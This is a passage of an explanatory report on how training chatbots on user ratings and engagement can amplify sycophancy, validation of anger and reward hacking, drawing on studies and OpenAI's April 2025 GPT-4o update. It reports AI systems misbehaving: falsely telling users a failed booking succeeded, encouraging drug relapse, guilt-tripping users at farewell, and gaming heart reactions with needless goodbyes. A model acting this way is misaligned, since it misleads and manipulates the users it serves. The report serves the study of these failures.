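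Chatbot replies can also get into training data through the web. If a user pastes a chatbot's indignant reply into a public Facebook post, Meta may train on it, even if another company's chatbot wrote it. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that the company would train on public posts and comments by adults in the EU, and on people's questions to Meta AI. The WildChat and LMSYS conversation datasets are also public, so one developer can train on conversations with another's chatbot.

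The customer's own furious post about the bank can enter training data in the same way, without any chatbot.

### What the terms allow

The terms for personal accounts differ mainly in their defaults and exceptions. The table draws on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's notice and, for Meta's opt-outs, Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024).

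| Company | Default | How to keep chats out of training | What happens if the user gives feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On for Free, Plus and Pro accounts | Switch off training for new chats, or use Temporary Chat | The whole conversation may go into training, even after an opt-out |
| Anthropic | The user makes a choice (see below) | Switch off training, or use Incognito chats | Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
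| Google | On for adults, as of March 2025 | Switch off the Keep Activity setting, or use temporary chats | With Keep Activity off, Google may use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats |
| Meta | On | Delete the chat; opt-outs only in Brazil and Europe | Meta records the feedback |

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents training on users' conversations as a choice that new users make at sign-up and existing users had to make by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms allow training unless the user disables it. Anthropic may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules.

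The opt-outs have limits. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that switching off the setting doesn't remove a user's data from training that has already started. Google's settings don't stop it from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services. PolitiFact said in November 2025 that Meta's users still couldn't opt out, though Meta says it doesn't train on private messages in Instagram, WhatsApp or Messenger.

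OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' conversations by default, so the moods people express when using an employer's account are less likely to reach the training data.

The exception for feedback adds to the selection problem. If our customer has opted out of training at OpenAI, the company won't train on her requests for recipes, but it may train on a whole conversation if she presses thumbs-down in a rage about the bank. Among people who have opted out, the developer therefore gets training data only from conversations that moved someone to give feedback.

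### What companies say they do

Most of these terms cover what a company *may* do, but a few company statements describe actual practice. OpenAI says ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out, and Google says it uses its reviewers' suggestions. OpenAI has also confirmed that it used thumbs ratings as a reward signal in the April 2025 update. In these statements, neither company discloses what share of its training data comes from users or whether it filters conversations by emotion.

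Legally required disclosures have so far revealed little about users' moods in training data. California requires developers to describe their training data, and PYMNTS reported in January 2026 that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic named general categories but no specific datasets. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts information from "our users or human trainers and researchers" into a single category, so readers can't tell which data came from users. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under EU rules, covers types and quantities of data, but even an exact total for user conversations wouldn't show whether angry ones were over-represented.

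A developer could check whether the conversations it selects for training differ in mood from all those it collects, without releasing anyone's messages. It could run an emotion classifier over both sets for a given month and publish the two averages. OpenAI has already run similar classifiers on ChatGPT conversations, so the method is practical.

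## Why would training on approval or engagement favour agreement?

Training on approval makes a chatbot write more of whatever people approve of, so the chatbot will favour agreement if people prefer agreement. Strong enough training can turn people's slight preference into a strong tendency in the chatbot. In experiments, such training has sometimes made models more sycophantic and sometimes less. Almost none of the experiments measured emotional tone, so they are only indirect evidence about mood.

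### From choices to scores

Suppose the bank customer writes that the managers are thieves, and the chatbot drafts two replies. One validates her by saying she has every right to be furious and the bank has behaved disgracefully. The other is calmer and explains how to find out why the account is frozen. The developer shows both to 100 angry customers, and 60 prefer the validating reply.

A reward model has to turn choices like these into a score for each reply. Developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which links the gap between two scores to how often people choose one reply over the other:

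P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal scores give an even split. Rearranging the formula shows that the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds here are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the validating reply should score ln 1.5, or about 0.41, more than the calmer one. A 90–10 split would give a gap of about 2.2.

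The reward model is usually a language model adapted to read a message and a reply and output a number. Training adjusts it until its predictions of how people split between replies fit their recorded choices as closely as possible. It can then score replies that nobody has rated, including replies in conversations unrelated to the bank.

### How 60% becomes 98%

The developer next trains the chatbot to write replies that score well. With no other constraint, the chatbot would settle on whichever reply scores highest, even a strange one that exploits a flaw in the reward model. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

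average reward − λ × distance from the starting model

The distance is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the replies the new model writes, and λ sets the price of moving. At the best trade-off, shifting a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing, so reward − λ × ln(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every reply. Solving for the new probability gives the standard result:

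new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / λ)

The formula uses ∝, meaning "is proportional to", because the probabilities must still be scaled to add up to 1. If the starting model is equally likely to write either reply, the new odds of validation are exp(0.41 / λ), which is 1.5 to the power 1/λ. The last column below shows the result if the starting model validates only 10% of the time.

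| λ | Validation after training, from 50% | Validation after training, from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |

At λ = 1, the chatbot that started at 50% ends up matching the customers' split. At λ = 0.1, it validates almost everyone, because dividing by 0.1 multiplies the same mild preference by ten. The direction of the shift depends entirely on which reply customers prefer. If 60 of the 100 customers had preferred the calmer reply, the chatbot would validate 40% of the time at λ = 1 and 2% at λ = 0.1.

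Suppose the customer's message has a tone score of −6, the validating reply −4 and the calmer one −1, and neutral messages still get neutral replies. Before training, the average reply to her scores −2.5, so the tone response (s) is about 0.42. After training, s is 0.47 at λ = 1 and 0.66 at λ = 0.1. Training has made the chatbot more responsive to anger without changing its baseline tone (b). In this example s can't exceed 0.67, because under this formula training only changes how often the model writes replies it could already have written.

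### What the formula assumes

The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the preference exactly and that training reaches the best possible trade-off. Real reward models learn from limited data, and real training may stop early or find shortcuts. The calculation also treats approval as the only reward. A developer could cancel the validating reply's advantage by giving the calmer reply a bonus of 0.41 for accuracy.

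A single score per reply hides disagreement between people. The 60–40 split might mean that every customer leans slightly towards validation, or that 60 of them always want it and 40 can't stand it. The reward model learns the same score gap in both cases. If the messages don't show which group a customer belongs to, the chatbot at λ = 0.1 will validate nearly all of the 40 as well.

Real chatbots also choose among far more than two replies, so training can make validation more common even when validating replies score lower on average than calm ones. Suppose the model could write one calm reply or any of ten validating ones. Raters prefer each of the first nine validating replies to the calm one by 60 to 40. The tenth tells the customer to smash the branch's windows, and 99% of raters prefer the calm reply. The tenth scores so badly that it pulls the validating replies' average below the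 calm reply's score. But if the model starts out calm half the time and spreads the other half evenly over the ten, training at λ = 1 still raises validation from 50% to 57%, because it nearly eliminates the tenth reply and makes the other nine more common.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) raises agreement with a user's false belief exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average value of exp(reward / λ) than correcting ones. (The paper writes β for 1/λ.) Under very light training, comparing the average rewards is enough. The size of the change also depends on the starting model. If that model almost never agrees with a particular falsehood, moderate training has little agreement to amplify.

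### Do raters reward agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, provided early evidence that people prefer replies that agree with them, to some extent. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public set of human preferences collected by Anthropic and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful. They then used those features to predict which reply people chose. On pairs held back for testing, the predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a large preference model trained on the same data.

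Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. With everything else equal, no single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points. By the formula above, though, even a 56–44 preference would turn an even split into 92–8 at λ = 0.1.

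Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model, a type of reward model, used to train Claude 2. They wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. The preference model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. The sycophantic replies had an advantage because the researchers had used another preference model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. The result therefore shows that such a model can favour a polished sycophantic reply over a correction, but it reveals little about how often this happens in ordinary use.

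Crowd workers, who were judging replies to somebody else, also preferred helpful corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings from the person who wrote the message would reward agreement more, since that person is more likely to share the mistaken belief. They haven't tested this, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did give higher ratings to replies that sided with them. If Shapira and colleagues are right, it would matter for developers who train on thumbs-up ratings.

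Optimising for the Claude 2 preference model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback on a text to the user's opinion of it, and repeated users' mistakes more often. Sharma and colleagues also tried best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and the preference model picks the highest-scoring one. This method made another Claude model less likely to repeat users' mistakes or adopt their wrong answers. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had probably contributed too.

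### The Starling exception

*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) reports the opposite result for one reward model. The paper studies feedback sycophancy, which is closer to tone than most measures of sycophancy. A user asks for comments on a poem and adds either "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 then judges whether the comments are more positive than those the model gives when the user expresses no opinion. A model that ignored the user's opinion would give warmer comments equally often in both cases, so the gap between the two rates roughly measures how far the reply's positivity follows the user's.

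Starling-LM, an open chatbot trained with a reward model called Starling-RM, was warmer 70% of the time when the user liked the poem and 7% when the user disliked it. But Starling-RM didn't favour feedback sycophancy, at least when Papadatos and Freedman used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies from OpenChat-3.5, the model Starling-LM was built from. The gap between liked and disliked poems shrank as the number of replies grew.

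Starling-LM, however, which was trained by reinforcement learning with Starling-RM, was marginally more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5. The difference could be noise, since the comparison used only 100 poems, or reinforcement learning could have brought out something that best-of-N selection didn't. The researchers suggest that Starling-RM may have avoided human biases because it learned from AI-generated preferences, or that it may have been too small to learn to reward flattery. They somewhat doubt the first explanation because the AI that generated the preferences was itself prone to sycophancy.

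The same kind of selection widened the gap when it used UltraRM, a larger reward model trained on a mixture of human and AI preferences. Papadatos and Freedman trained a simple classifier to detect sycophancy in UltraRM's internal activity and subtracted its output from the reward. Selection with this penalty reduced sycophancy. Developers who can measure an unwanted habit can therefore change the reward to discourage it, as long as the measurement stays accurate during training.

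### When preference training makes it worse

Shapira and colleagues tested their rule on public reward models in 2026. For each prompt, which contained a misconception, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the misconception and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing replies had the higher average reward. Best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. So the same reward model can make a chatbot more agreeable about one subject and more willing to correct people about another. These changes would partly cancel out in an average over all prompts.

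In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models at successive stages of training, including before preference training started. One of their benchmarks covers social sycophancy, including whether a reply emotionally validates the user, avoids direct guidance and accepts the user's framing of a problem. The table shows the average share of replies that did these things.

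| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on example replies | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Most of the rise in sycophancy came from training the models to imitate example replies, and emotional validation in particular jumped at that stage in all three models. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons across the three benchmarks, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

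This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only cause, but human preferences could still have contributed. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example replies. Those replies could have carried a tendency to validate users, which the smaller models then learned by imitation. Yang and colleagues say they can't rule this out. If it happened, a habit learned from one company's users could also spread to models that were never trained on those users' ratings.

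The stage at which sycophancy appears also depends on which behaviour researchers count as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguish agreeing with a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", from dropping a correct answer after the user objects. Models already agreed with claims in the question after pretraining, but dropping correct answers was largely absent until post-training. In Tülu 3, this second behaviour peaked after fine-tuning and fell during preference training, whereas in OLMo 2 it rose at every stage.

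In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints (saved versions of a model during training) from 30 model lineages. They wrote the model's first answer themselves, so that every version had the same position to defend or abandon. Most lineages already gave way to users before post-training, which then moved the average up or down. But post-training largely determined which questions a model gave way on. An update might therefore make a chatbot more compliant with angry customers and less compliant with other users, while leaving its average sycophancy unchanged.

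### The trait can hide in ordinary data

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured sycophancy in OLMo 3 before and after preference training. Its developers used direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. The researchers asked the model factual multiple-choice questions and had the user object when it answered correctly. The model abandoned 12% of its correct answers before preference training and 32% after it.

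In about half the training pairs, a large model wrote the preferred reply and a small model wrote the rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to an objection. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, it abandoned 35% of its correct answers. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's replies were preferred, the figure fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairings of models, the ratio between the two models' sycophancy explained about three-quarters of the variation in sycophancy of the model trained on their replies.

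The pairs looked harmless. Only 4% contained more than one exchange, and a search found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact, none of which showed the model giving in. OLMo 3 had picked up a habit from small differences across many replies. Tone might spread in the same way, though nobody in this group tested it. If it does, a developer who removed every angry conversation from the training data might still pass on the anger-matching habits of the model that wrote the remaining replies.

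The size of these effects depends a lot on the test. Yang and colleagues tested the same stage of the same model, OLMo 3, with open-ended mathematical and medical questions and a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals. The rate at which the model gave in rose by only 3.3 points, from 60.5% to 63.8%. The starting rate was already high, which left less room for an increase.

A bigger problem with applying these studies to collective mood is that automatic judges or fixed rules chose many of the preferred replies in the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 data, whereas a developer might train a deployed chatbot on ratings from its own users. A small effect in these models is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a developer trained on a week of thumbs-up ratings from angry customers.

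### Learning whom to validate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied training on user ratings, using simulated users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had been through safety training. The model talked to the simulated users, and other language models judged whether each user would be pleased. Training then made the praised replies more likely and the criticised ones less likely. The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

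In one setting, a therapy chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage users who said they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, because they rewarded it for doing so. In another, a chatbot learned to claim that a failed travel booking had gone through, because users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error.

The researchers then had most of the therapy users reward sensible advice and a minority reward encouragement. The minority's background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Further tests suggested that this could happen without the descriptions calling anyone gullible.

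A small minority is enough because the formula applies separately to each message. If a message reveals what kind of person is writing, the model can earn a high reward from both groups by treating them differently. Anger is easy to detect, so if angry users reward validation and calm users reward calm, training can raise s while the average tone barely changes. An overall measure might also miss the change. After the therapy chatbot was trained with 2% susceptible users, it scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

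Attempts to prevent the problem had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the total. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips instead.

The simulation shows what training can do when susceptible users reward harmful advice, but not whether real users rate replies that way. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users do so, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions were unrealistic. Simulated users also have no mood to improve or worsen. A real customer might give a furious reply a thumbs-up and regret it days later, but the simulation doesn't include later regret. OpenAI's use of thumbs ratings in its April 2025 update is closer to a real test of the idea.

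### When the goal is to keep people talking

A developer who trains for engagement cares how long users stay or whether they return, which can differ from whether they liked a reply. A pleasant conversation can win approval and bring someone back the next day, but the two goals conflict when the best reply is short. If the chatbot gives our customer the right phone number at once, she may press thumbs-up and close the window, while a vague reply might keep her typing for another ten minutes.

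Measures of engagement can also conflict with each other. A vague reply that lengthens a user's session on Monday may put her off coming back on Tuesday. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggested that warmth holds people's attention only up to a point.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai, a companion app, optimised its chatbots for engagement. The team trained a reward model on users' behaviour, such as whether a conversation continued after a reply. The app's language model then generated several candidate replies, and the reward model selected which one to send. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this method made conversations up to 70% longer and increased retention by more than 30%.

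The Chai experiment shows that a company can raise engagement by learning from users' behaviour. It doesn't show that the chosen replies were more agreeable, or that anyone felt better or worse. Selecting replies didn't itself change the language model, but the researchers planned to retrain the language model and the reward model in turn on new conversations, which would let users' behaviour shape later models.

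Research on farewells shows how engagement can rise while the conversation gets less pleasant. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six companion apps. In roughly two in five, the chatbot responded with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss by leaving. One of the six, the wellness app Flourish, did none of this, so companion chatbots don't have to behave this way.

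The researchers also ran experiments in which people tried to end a chat and received either a manipulative reply or an ordinary one. The manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, accounted for the increase. Some people stayed to argue. The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that uses them may lose users in the long run.

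These are the clearest signs that training for engagement could reward a chatbot for making people angry, even when those people would rate its replies badly. But the audit can't show whether the apps' chatbots learned such farewells from engagement rewards, fiction, or instructions written by their developers.

### Does training for warmth bring agreement with it?

A developer might train a model only for a warmer style, without rewarding agreement. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested what else this training changes. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on replies rewritten to sound warmer with the same content, then compared the warmer models with the originals on questions about general facts, medical knowledge, conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

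The warm versions had an error rate about seven percentage points higher on average. The difference grew to about 12 points when the researchers added a sentence expressing the user's sadness. The warm versions were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Models fine-tuned in the same way to sound cold showed no comparable loss of accuracy, so the warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, probably caused the extra errors.

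This complicates the distinction between baseline tone and tone response. Developers who make a chatbot warmer may only intend to raise b, but here the content of the replies also came to depend more on the user's mood. Perhaps the models had learned from human writing that people comforting someone sad tend not to contradict them. A warm style made endorsements no more convincing in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, but training a model to be warm can change what it endorses.

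The experiments used example replies, with no ratings or engagement data, so they don't show that user feedback would produce the same change. They also measured errors, and a wrong but comforting answer may make a sad user feel better for a while. If users give such answers a thumbs-up, a developer who trains on approval would reward the error along with the warmth.

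## What happened when chatbots were trained on users' reactions?

The result depended on which reaction the developer rewarded. In the three best-documented cases, one Meta chatbot's replies became more provocative or more pleasant depending on which reaction Meta rewarded, another Meta chatbot became more cheerful and said goodbye too often, and OpenAI's ChatGPT became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. Both companies recorded what users did, but neither published measurements of how users felt in these cases.

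### BlenderBot

BlenderBot was a chatbot for casual conversation that Meta put online in 2022. Meta later released records of conversations from August 2022 to January 2023, containing 3.1 million messages from the chatbot and as many from users. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* to test whether the chatbot could improve by learning from people's behaviour, without explicit ratings.

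The researchers labelled each of the chatbot's messages as good or bad according to what the user did next. Under the simplest rule, a message was good if the user answered it. A second rule required an answer of at least 20 words. Two others required an answer of at least five words that an existing classifier judged positive or joyful. For each rule, they trained a small language model to predict the label from the conversation up to that point. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies to each test conversation, and the predictor picked the one with the best score.

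This is selection rather than training, because BlenderBot itself stayed the same. But the researchers cite work on other language tasks in which selection and reinforcement learning performed similarly, so the results suggest what training on each signal might reward.

The researchers used GPT-3.5 to classify whether the selected replies were controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched their judgements more than 90% of the time. Crowd workers compared each selected reply with BlenderBot's normal one. The last column below is the percentage of comparisons the selected replies won minus the percentage they lost.

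| Replies selected to get | Controversial | Unfriendly | Crowd workers' preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Normal replies) | 17.0% | 9.0% | – |
| Any answer | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1.0 |
| An answer of 20 words or more | 17.0% | 12.5% | +12.0 |
| A positive answer | 9.5% | 6.0% | +6.5 |
| A joyful answer | 8.5% | 6.0% | +9.5 |

Each percentage is based on 200 replies. Selecting for any answer raised the number of controversial replies from 34 to 49, an increase that chance could just about explain. Selecting for joy instead lowered it to 17. The gap between 49 and 17 is much too large to be chance, so the choice of signal clearly mattered. The differences in unfriendliness are small and could be due to chance.

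### Why the signal decided the direction

Suppose our bank customer tells BlenderBot about her frozen account. It could reply, "You should have known better than to trust that bank," or "That sounds stressful. I hope the bank sorts it out soon." She would probably answer the first at some length, but she might have nothing to say to the second.

If the developer rewards any reply from the user, insults have an advantage. Furious and grateful replies get the same label, so the predictor learns to favour whatever makes people reply, including provocation. Pang and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their results. If the developer rewards joy instead, a furious reply counts as a failure and insults lose their advantage.

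The 20-word rule has the same weakness as the "any answer" rule, because a tirade can also run past 20 words. Yet crowd workers liked the resulting replies best. They were judging someone else's conversation and were told to look for replies that were sensible, engaging and friendly. A developer who relied on their overall judgment could easily have missed a small rise in unfriendliness.

Rewarding joy also has a drawback. The researchers warn that a chatbot with fewer controversial messages may also avoid serious subjects, including indignation about social injustice. With the bank customer, the most reliable way to get a joyful answer might be to ask about her weekend plans. That would make the chatbot's replies less angry, but she might not want to change the subject.

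The selected replies were never sent to users, so nobody knows how users would have reacted to them. The predictors were also fairly weak. The joy predictor was right 67.5% of the time on a test set where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Pang and colleagues report their most relevant result for anger in a footnote. They also tried to predict whether the user's next message would express anger or disgust, but dropped that signal because the predictor was right only about 55% of the time, little better than chance, even with the user's earlier messages as input. With this data and a small model, a developer could hardly have used such predictions to penalise replies that make people angry. A larger model might do better.

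### One heart per thousand messages

Two years later, another team at Meta trained a chatbot on users' reactions and tested it on the public. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training on the Love Reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI assistant can leave by pressing and holding a message. Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages get one.

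The researchers chose hearts partly because hearts had a stronger positive link than thumbs-up or thumbs-down with new users still being active in their second week. People who like the assistant are more likely both to leave hearts and to return, so getting someone to leave a heart wouldn't necessarily make them return.

The team then built a reward model that estimates the probability that a user will leave a heart, based on up to ten turns of conversation and the assistant's latest reply. A random sample of a million messages would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so the researchers added more hearted messages until these made up 10% of the training examples. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model would rank the hearted one higher about 85% of the time.

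It could also predict how users would react to whole versions of the assistant. Across ten earlier versions, each version's average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested it on users. Han and colleagues suggest using the scores to help decide which versions to release, so users' past reactions could influence that choice as well as the training.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained three versions of Llama 3, Meta's open model. All three were rewarded for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. During training, the model wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the one that scored best, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The researchers then ran an A/B test in which each version answered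 at least a million prompts from real users.

| Measure | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% (97 more per million prompts) with the smaller weight and by 28% (280 more per million) with the larger one. The smaller increase is rather uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 187 more hearts per million prompts. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The larger increase is much harder to attribute to chance.

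Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero, so only the gaps between them are meaningful. The helpfulness model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which lets us convert the gaps into preferences. A gap of 0.07 means annotators would prefer the version without the heart reward about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%. The loss is modest, but it doesn't fit very well with the researchers' summary that the training maintained helpfulness.

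The most visible change was in tone. The researchers read samples and found the heart-trained versions more positive and "bubbly", with more exclamation marks. A sentiment classifier also rated them more positive. Reply length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people are most likely to express their moods.

### Bye! Sending love!

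The heart-trained versions also learned to write farewells. Users tended to leave a heart as they finished a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Those hearts may have been for the help that came before the farewell.

This is reward hacking, because it raises the measured reward without serving the measure's purpose. In one example, a user had just said hello, and the reward model gave a high score to a reply saying it had been nice chatting. Of the two heart-trained versions, the one with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone typing gibberish. Both versions ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original.

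Saying "bye" probably accounts for little of the rise in hearts, though. With the larger weight, about 21,000 more replies per million contained the word. If each had twice the usual 0.1% chance of a heart, that would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. The warmer tone and farewells that don't use the word could each account for some of the rest.

The manipulative companion apps in the audit of farewells pressed users to stay, whereas Meta's model, which was trained on heart reactions, pushed them to leave. Either behaviour can score well on a measure that a company might call positive feedback.

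### A more cheerful model may not follow moods more closely

Meta's experiment shows that baseline tone (b) rose, but it can't show whether tone response (s) changed. In the linear model of reply tone, the average reply's tone equals b plus s times the average message's tone. If happy and unhappy messages roughly cancel out, the average message is close to neutral, so s has almost no effect on the average reply and the rise in average positivity must come mostly from b.

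Before training, when s was 0.4, the reply to an angry message at −6 scored −1.4. The table shows how that reply might score if training raises b from 1 to 2.

| What happens to s | Average reply across all users | Reply to the angry message |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Stays at 0.4 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Rises to 0.8 | 2.0 | −2.8 |

All three models look equally cheerful on average, but the third is angrier with the angry customer than the old model was.

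Han and colleagues published one example of two scored replies to an unhappy user. Both replies said sorry and offered to listen. The lower-scoring one also asked what was on the user's mind, while the higher-scoring one consoled the user rather than mirroring their mood, adding that "tough times are temporary" and listing places to get help. In another example, the reward model preferred a reply that wished a grateful user a day "filled with joy, love, and positivity" to a plainer goodbye. If training brightened replies to happy users more than replies to unhappy ones, s would rise, but we can't tell from two chosen examples whether that happened. The team had a sentiment classifier and the users' messages, so they could estimate s by comparing the tone of replies to happy, neutral and unhappy users.

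The researchers didn't measure users' moods either. People may have left more hearts because they felt better, or because a heart seemed like the natural reply to a gushing message. An unhappy user might see a list of resources as caring, or as a polite way of ending the conversation.

As with thumbs ratings, a bank freeze would affect a model trained this way only if the freeze changed which replies people prefer. Hearts might not show such a change, because angry people probably leave few of them. The reward model would then have to predict angry people's preferences mostly from what happier people liked.

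### ChatGPT's April update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o reached far more people, because GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update combined several changes, including newer data, better use of memory and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the launch from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. The clear winner was a version staff called HH. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

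Before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI launched HH because its metrics were good, despite the doubts of a few experts.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Many users soon complained on social media about the chatbot's eager, chipper tone. A reporter for Fortune (2025) had asked ChatGPT for feedback on an outline, and it called the material "amazing" and "a game-changer". The reporter enjoyed the praise at first, but then began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever point out a second-rate idea.

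OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a longer account on 2 May.

In its longer account, OpenAI admitted that besides flattering people, the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". This admission matters most for collective mood. Most of the public complaints were about unwanted cheerfulness, which suggests a higher b, but a model that is also harsher when people are angry would have a higher s as well.

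A chatbot can fuel anger in a calm voice, for example by agreeing with a customer that the managers are thieves. OpenAI's account gives no example of an angry exchange and no figure for how often this happened or how angry anyone became, so we can't tell from it how large the effect was, or whether tone or stance caused it. The account is still worth taking seriously, because OpenAI had the best data and little reason to make its own product sound worse.

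### Can we blame the thumbs?

Users' ratings probably contributed to the problem, but how much is unknown. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the sycophancy together. Combined, they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had likely amplified the shift, since user feedback can favour agreement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more definitely that staff found they had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

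To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have to train the same update with and without it and compare the two models. OpenAI tested each change separately, but it had no launch test for sycophancy at the time, so a change could look beneficial on its own and still have made the model more sycophantic.

The earlier versions weren't a clean comparison either, because users' approval had already helped shape GPT-4o in another way. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, says that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices.

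OpenAI described the version it restored, from late March, as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the restored version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to restore an older version because it would lose improvements in maths, science and coding.

### How a fair test picked the wrong model

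The A/B test correctly showed that users liked HH. But it measured ratings, choices between replies and patterns of use, all of which can improve when a chatbot flatters people.

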